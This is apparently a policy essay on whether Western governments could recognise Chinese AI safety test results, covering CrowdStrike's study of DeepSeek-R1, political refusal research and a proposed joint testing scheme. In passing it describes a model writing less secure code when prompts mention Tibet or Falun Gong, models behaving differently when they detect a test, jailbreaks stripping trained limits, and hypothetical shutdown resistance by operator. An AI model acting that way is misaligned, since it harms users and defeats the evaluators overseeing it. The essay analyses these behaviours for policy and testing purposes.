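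Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, makes the political case for separating catastrophic risks from content rules. He says China's rule on core socialist values undermines British commitments to free expression, and he doesn't want Britain to work with China on every AI issue. But no government wants it to be easy for a terrorist to build a biological weapon, so he recommends carefully limited cooperation on dangers of that kind.

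### Which Chinese body could issue the result?

Each candidate lacks something that a foreign regulator would want.

| Body | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Power to keep a service off the market | Runs the content rules and lacks specialists in catastrophic risk |
| CnAISDA | Contacts with foreign institutes and with most Chinese experts | Relies on its members to run tests and can't block a release |
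| Shanghai AI Lab | Experience of frontier testing, with published methods | Builds models itself and can't block a release |
| CAICT | Links to developers and to the industry ministry | Has treated hazardous chemicals as a content problem |
| A new AI safety regulator | Could have both specialists and legal power | Doesn't exist yet |

CnAISDA has at least shown interest in catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons.

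China may create a new AI safety regulator. According to Singer, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a 2024 meeting that set long-term economic and social policy, stressed the need for one. The plenum's decision linked AI safety to public and national security, so the new regulator might share the CAC's interest in political stability. Its usefulness abroad would depend on whether it reported tests for weapons risks separately from content tests.

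For now, the most workable arrangement would be for Shanghai AI Lab or another CnAISDA member to test a different developer's model, and for CnAISDA to send the result abroad. The CAC, as the content regulator, could receive a copy of the report but could not edit or sign it. However, none of the signatories would have the power to delay a dangerous release. The arrangement would only be a start, because IDAIS called for developers to prove their systems' safety to a domestic authority.

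A scheme that required independence from the Party would fail at once, because no Chinese candidate has it. A Western government could instead ask for narrower protections, such as requiring the laboratory to publish its method before testing, take no money from the developer and release every result, including failures, on a fixed date. Western aviation regulators already rely on some findings from a Chinese state body, after years of checking its work. These protections would be less effective if an intelligence agency ordered the laboratory to hide a result, so the Western government would also need to repeat some tests itself.

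### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

Separate paperwork would achieve little if political training changed how a model behaved in safety tests. The best-known evidence for this possibility is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested the full version of DeepSeek-R1 by running the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the answers.

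They wrote 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer. One description might be a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, while another gave no details. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The customer had nothing to do with the programming task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code for everyone. A second AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

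Without any trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When CrowdStrike's researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

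DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always agreed. It often worked out a detailed plan for the task in its written reasoning before refusing. The researchers had added no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

The coding result is less certain than it appears. Each description produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. A gap that large would be unusual in a single comparison, but a few of the 121 descriptions could show one by chance. CrowdStrike calls several effects statistically significant but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

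The AI judge that scored the answers also adds some uncertainty. In a human check of 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but a judge that marked code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet could create a false one. The researchers also tested prompts that named the Islamic State as the customer, which could help show whether the model writes worse code for any group it associates with harm, but they give no separate figure for those prompts.

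CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests a form of emergent misalignment, in which training that favoured the Party's views may have taught the model to link words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities, and the link then affected unrelated work.

### Other evidence on political training

No other team appears to have published a replication of the coding experiment. The closest independent work examines refusals and political answers. *R1dacted* (2025) uses more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors to confirm that the model has political limits specific to China. Smaller models trained on R1's answers inherit the limits imperfectly, and a simple jailbreak removes most of them. Testing the original model therefore can't replace testing the models trained on its answers.

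Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined whether political limits and safety refusals share the same mechanisms inside models. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. Frank compared these numbers for political and ordinary prompts to find a direction that marks political sensitivity. He used the same method to find a direction for harmful requests, then measured the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 would mean the directions are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

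The cosine was close to zero in four of the five models: Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi and Microsoft's Phi. In Z.AI's GLM, it reached 0.93 in the early layers with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set. Frank also removed the political direction from four models. GLM, DeepSeek and Phi then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers to political questions. Qwen made up history, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen.

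This is encouraging for a separate core, but only two of the four models, Qwen and DeepSeek, show heavy political control existing apart from safety refusals. Phi is an American model included for comparison, and Yi rarely refuses political questions. The evidence is also limited because all five models are small and Frank worked alone. Two directions can be unrelated even if the behaviours affect each other in more complicated ways.

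Political limits can also make a model look safer than it is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China, and the models that refused most were not the hardest to trick. They can't show that Chinese regulation caused the difference. But if the same pattern held for weapons, a model might refuse to help poison Chongqing's water supply but agree to help poison Lyon's, and a tester who asked only about Chongqing would overestimate the model's safety.

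It is hard to tell from a refusal alone why a model refused. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate the reasons by replacing pointed political prompts with a bland question about whether the model could discuss the topic. They counted refusals of the bland question as censorship and found such refusals in most of the seven models they tested. Counting refusals can also miss political control. Frank found that newer Qwen models no longer refused sensitive questions in Chinese and gave strongly pro-Party answers instead.

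These problems matter less for weapons tests than for tests of loss of control. To find out whether a model can help with a pathogen, testers can retrain it until it stops refusing, whatever the reason for the refusals, and then measure its knowledge. Political training would affect the result only if it had damaged that knowledge, as removing the political direction did in Qwen.

A shutdown test, however, measures the model's behaviour itself, so testers can't train that behaviour away. A model might obey an operator in Shanghai but resist one it associated with Falun Gong. Nobody has shown that this happens, but CrowdStrike's result makes it worth checking. Testers could repeat the shutdown test with several operators and report any difference.

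### What rivals can safely share

A shared test also has to be safe for both governments to use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working with a rival. Cooperation might make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then assesses four areas of technical work.

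| Area | Example | Difficulty for rivals | A main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that an audit reported its results accurately | Lower | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on a safety framework or the definition of an AI incident | Lower | Governments might push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | Higher | A partner might misuse or tamper with it |
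| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | Higher | Testers might reveal secrets or ways to draw out dangerous abilities |

Recognition seems to require evaluations, which are among the harder areas for cooperation. But two governments can agree on a written method and on ways to check results while each runs its own tests, so most of the cooperation would be on protocols and verification. Bucknall and colleagues also note that some evaluations are much less sensitive than others, so the difficulty depends on what the governments choose to test.

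### A minimal scheme

A scheme for one Western government and China could work as follows.

1. The two governments agree on a short list of harms and describe each one by what a model does. They could begin with help in making biological weapons and resistance to being shut down, and leave out manipulation and extremism. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* offers a starting point. It came from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarizes its red lines as covering AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators.

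2. Their specialists write down the test method, including the tasks, the tools the model may use, how hard testers must try and how they mark the answers. The method includes neutral and politically sensitive versions of the same task. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot already provide open testing software, so the governments wouldn't have to build a joint platform.

3. They set a score that counts as an early warning. IDAIS proposed light testing for models below such a threshold and stricter checks above it. Each government still decides what to do about a high score, because it has recognized only the measurement.

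4. The laboratory proves which model it tested. For open weights it can publish a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. For a closed model it needs tamper-evident records of what ran.

5. A Chinese and a Western team test the same model separately. Each seals its results before seeing the other's, so that neither can copy.

6. The teams exchange scores, methods and some harmless sample questions. They keep dangerous answers secret, and neither receives the weights of a closed model from the other.

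7. They test again if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, if someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities, or after a fixed period such as six months.

At first this would cost more than having no agreement, because both sides would do all the work. If the results agreed for a year or two, each government could then save money by accepting most of the other's reports and repeating a random sample. If it repeated one in four and a repeat always exposed a false result, a laboratory that falsified three reports would have a 58% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.75³). Falsifying ten would raise that chance to 94%.

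A Western government would still need its own testers to repeat the tests. The statement from the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London, reprinted in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), similarly urges each leading AI jurisdiction to develop its own capacity to test for cyber and biological dangers. It also calls for thresholds that trigger testing before release, backed by a legal compact as well as voluntary promises. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the beginnings of the US–China dialogue, which would be one place to negotiate the list of harms.

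### A hypothetical biology test

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a new model. Two months before release, a team in Shanghai and a team in London receive the weights and confirm that their copies have the same hash.

Both teams use the same 200 questions about planning and correcting laboratory work with a harmless microbe. Earlier research has shown that a model that does well on these questions is also likely to be useful for work with dangerous microbes. The agreed warning level is a score of 60%. Each team first retrains the model so that it no longer refuses, then runs the test and seals its score.

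The Shanghai team reports 52%, below the warning level, and the London team reports 68%, above it. With 200 questions, a 16-point gap would rarely arise by chance. Both teams used the same model and questions, so the difference probably comes from how they retrained the model or marked its answers.

They exchange some of the answers and find they mark them the same way. London had retrained the model for longer and on more relevant material. Shanghai repeats the test with London's method and gets 66%, which is close enough to 68% for chance to explain the difference. Both now report that the model has crossed the warning level.

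The teams also check for political effects by running all 200 questions three times with a neutral description of the customer and three times with one that mentions Tibet. They need this many answers because with fewer, they could easily miss an effect as small as CrowdStrike's 8 points. The scores barely change between the two descriptions.

The final agreement shows that two teams with different governments can get the same result from the same model. It also makes it much less likely that one team filed a false report or made a careless mistake. The first round was useful too, because Shanghai's result was honest but too low. A Western government that accepted it would have missed the warning, and checking for dishonesty would not have found the problem.

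But the agreement doesn't show that 68% is the model's true limit, since a better method might produce a higher score. Both teams might also be wrong in the same way about which skills matter. Answering questions is easier than growing a microbe, and the London IDAIS statement distinguishes models' strong results on written laboratory protocols from their more limited help to non-experts in a real laboratory. Neither government could learn anything about hacking or loss of control from a good result in biology.

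The Shanghai team knew that London would check its work, so the example doesn't prove that the team would be honest about a model London couldn't test. The example also doesn't settle what should happen next. China might allow the release because similar models are already available, while Britain might want the company to remove some of the model's biological knowledge first.

### Why open and closed weights matter

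Once a company publishes a model's weights, a Western government has little need for a Chinese assessment. It can download the model, retrain it and run any test it likes, as the US testing centre CAISI did with DeepSeek. The Chinese assessment may still save time or identify a danger that Western testers overlooked, but Western governments can check its findings themselves.

This help comes late, though, because nobody can recall published weights. Before release, a foreign government needs either early access to the model or someone else's assessment result. Recognition could therefore matter for open models in the few weeks before release, but it matters much less afterwards.

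Testers also have to distinguish a model's weights from the service that runs it. Liu and colleagues explain that limits trained into the weights are present in every copy, whereas filters on a company's servers affect only that company's service. A good result from a filtered chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how a downloaded copy will behave.

Closed models bring the whole problem back. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A Western laboratory could send questions to such a model over the internet, but Alibaba could see the questions, block some of them or change the model between tests. The laboratory couldn't retrain the model to find its limits without Alibaba's help. A Chinese team with full access could run a much better test, but foreigners would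 have no easy way to check it.

One solution is to let Western testers work on Alibaba's premises under agreed rules. Another is to prove facts about the test without revealing the model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights or data. Dong also wants AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

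Such a proof could show that a particular closed model gave particular answers. It wouldn't show that the questions were good, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Dong acknowledges. The methods are also new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a subject for research.

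American closed models create the same difficulty for China. Dong writes that, from Beijing's perspective, tests built around US companies' closed models are inseparable from those companies' interests. Access is difficult to arrange even between American companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A similar agreement between Alibaba and a Western government would probably take longer.

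### Objections to a narrow core

A good test can itself be dangerous. A list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen would help a terrorist, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise test could guide someone trying to build a dangerous model. Methods for drawing out hidden abilities can also make a rival's models more capable. The teams can reduce these risks by using harmless microbes and exchanging scores without the answers. They could also run secret questions in a sealed computing environment, which Bucknall and colleagues think is possible, based on early experiments. But each side can check less as the other hides more, so the scheme will work best for tasks that experts already discuss in public.

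Cyber tests are harder to share because each government may want to keep what the tests reveal for its own hacking. The governments could leave hacking out of the first agreement without losing much of its value for biology. Later they could test models on flaws that software makers have already repaired. They also have some reason to cooperate on cyber tests, because a criminal group that can shut down hospitals threatens both countries, and the London statement warned that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year.

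A third worry is that "control" may mean control by the Party. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "under human control", and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research organization MIRI, includes a Chinese statement that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Neither phrase specifies who should have control. The agreed test can avoid the question by checking whether a model stops when its authorized operator tells it to, whoever that is. A model that obeyed a police state could still pass. A Western government would have to accept this and use other laws to decide whether anyone should sell or use such a model.

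The most political objection is that recognition would imply approval of Chinese censorship. Alibaba might advertise that Britain had accepted its safety tests, and state media might present this as praise for the whole Chinese system. The governments can weaken that claim by keeping the CAC's filing number and signature off the report and by stating which tests they accept. They could also recognize results for models that have never been filed with the CAC.

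Some people would still misunderstand the agreement, and critics of the Chinese government could reasonably dislike any official cooperation with a body close to it. But the content rules would apply in China with or without the agreement. A Western government that refused a reliable biology result because of those rules would not make Chinese chatbots any freer, and it would know less about a danger to its own people.
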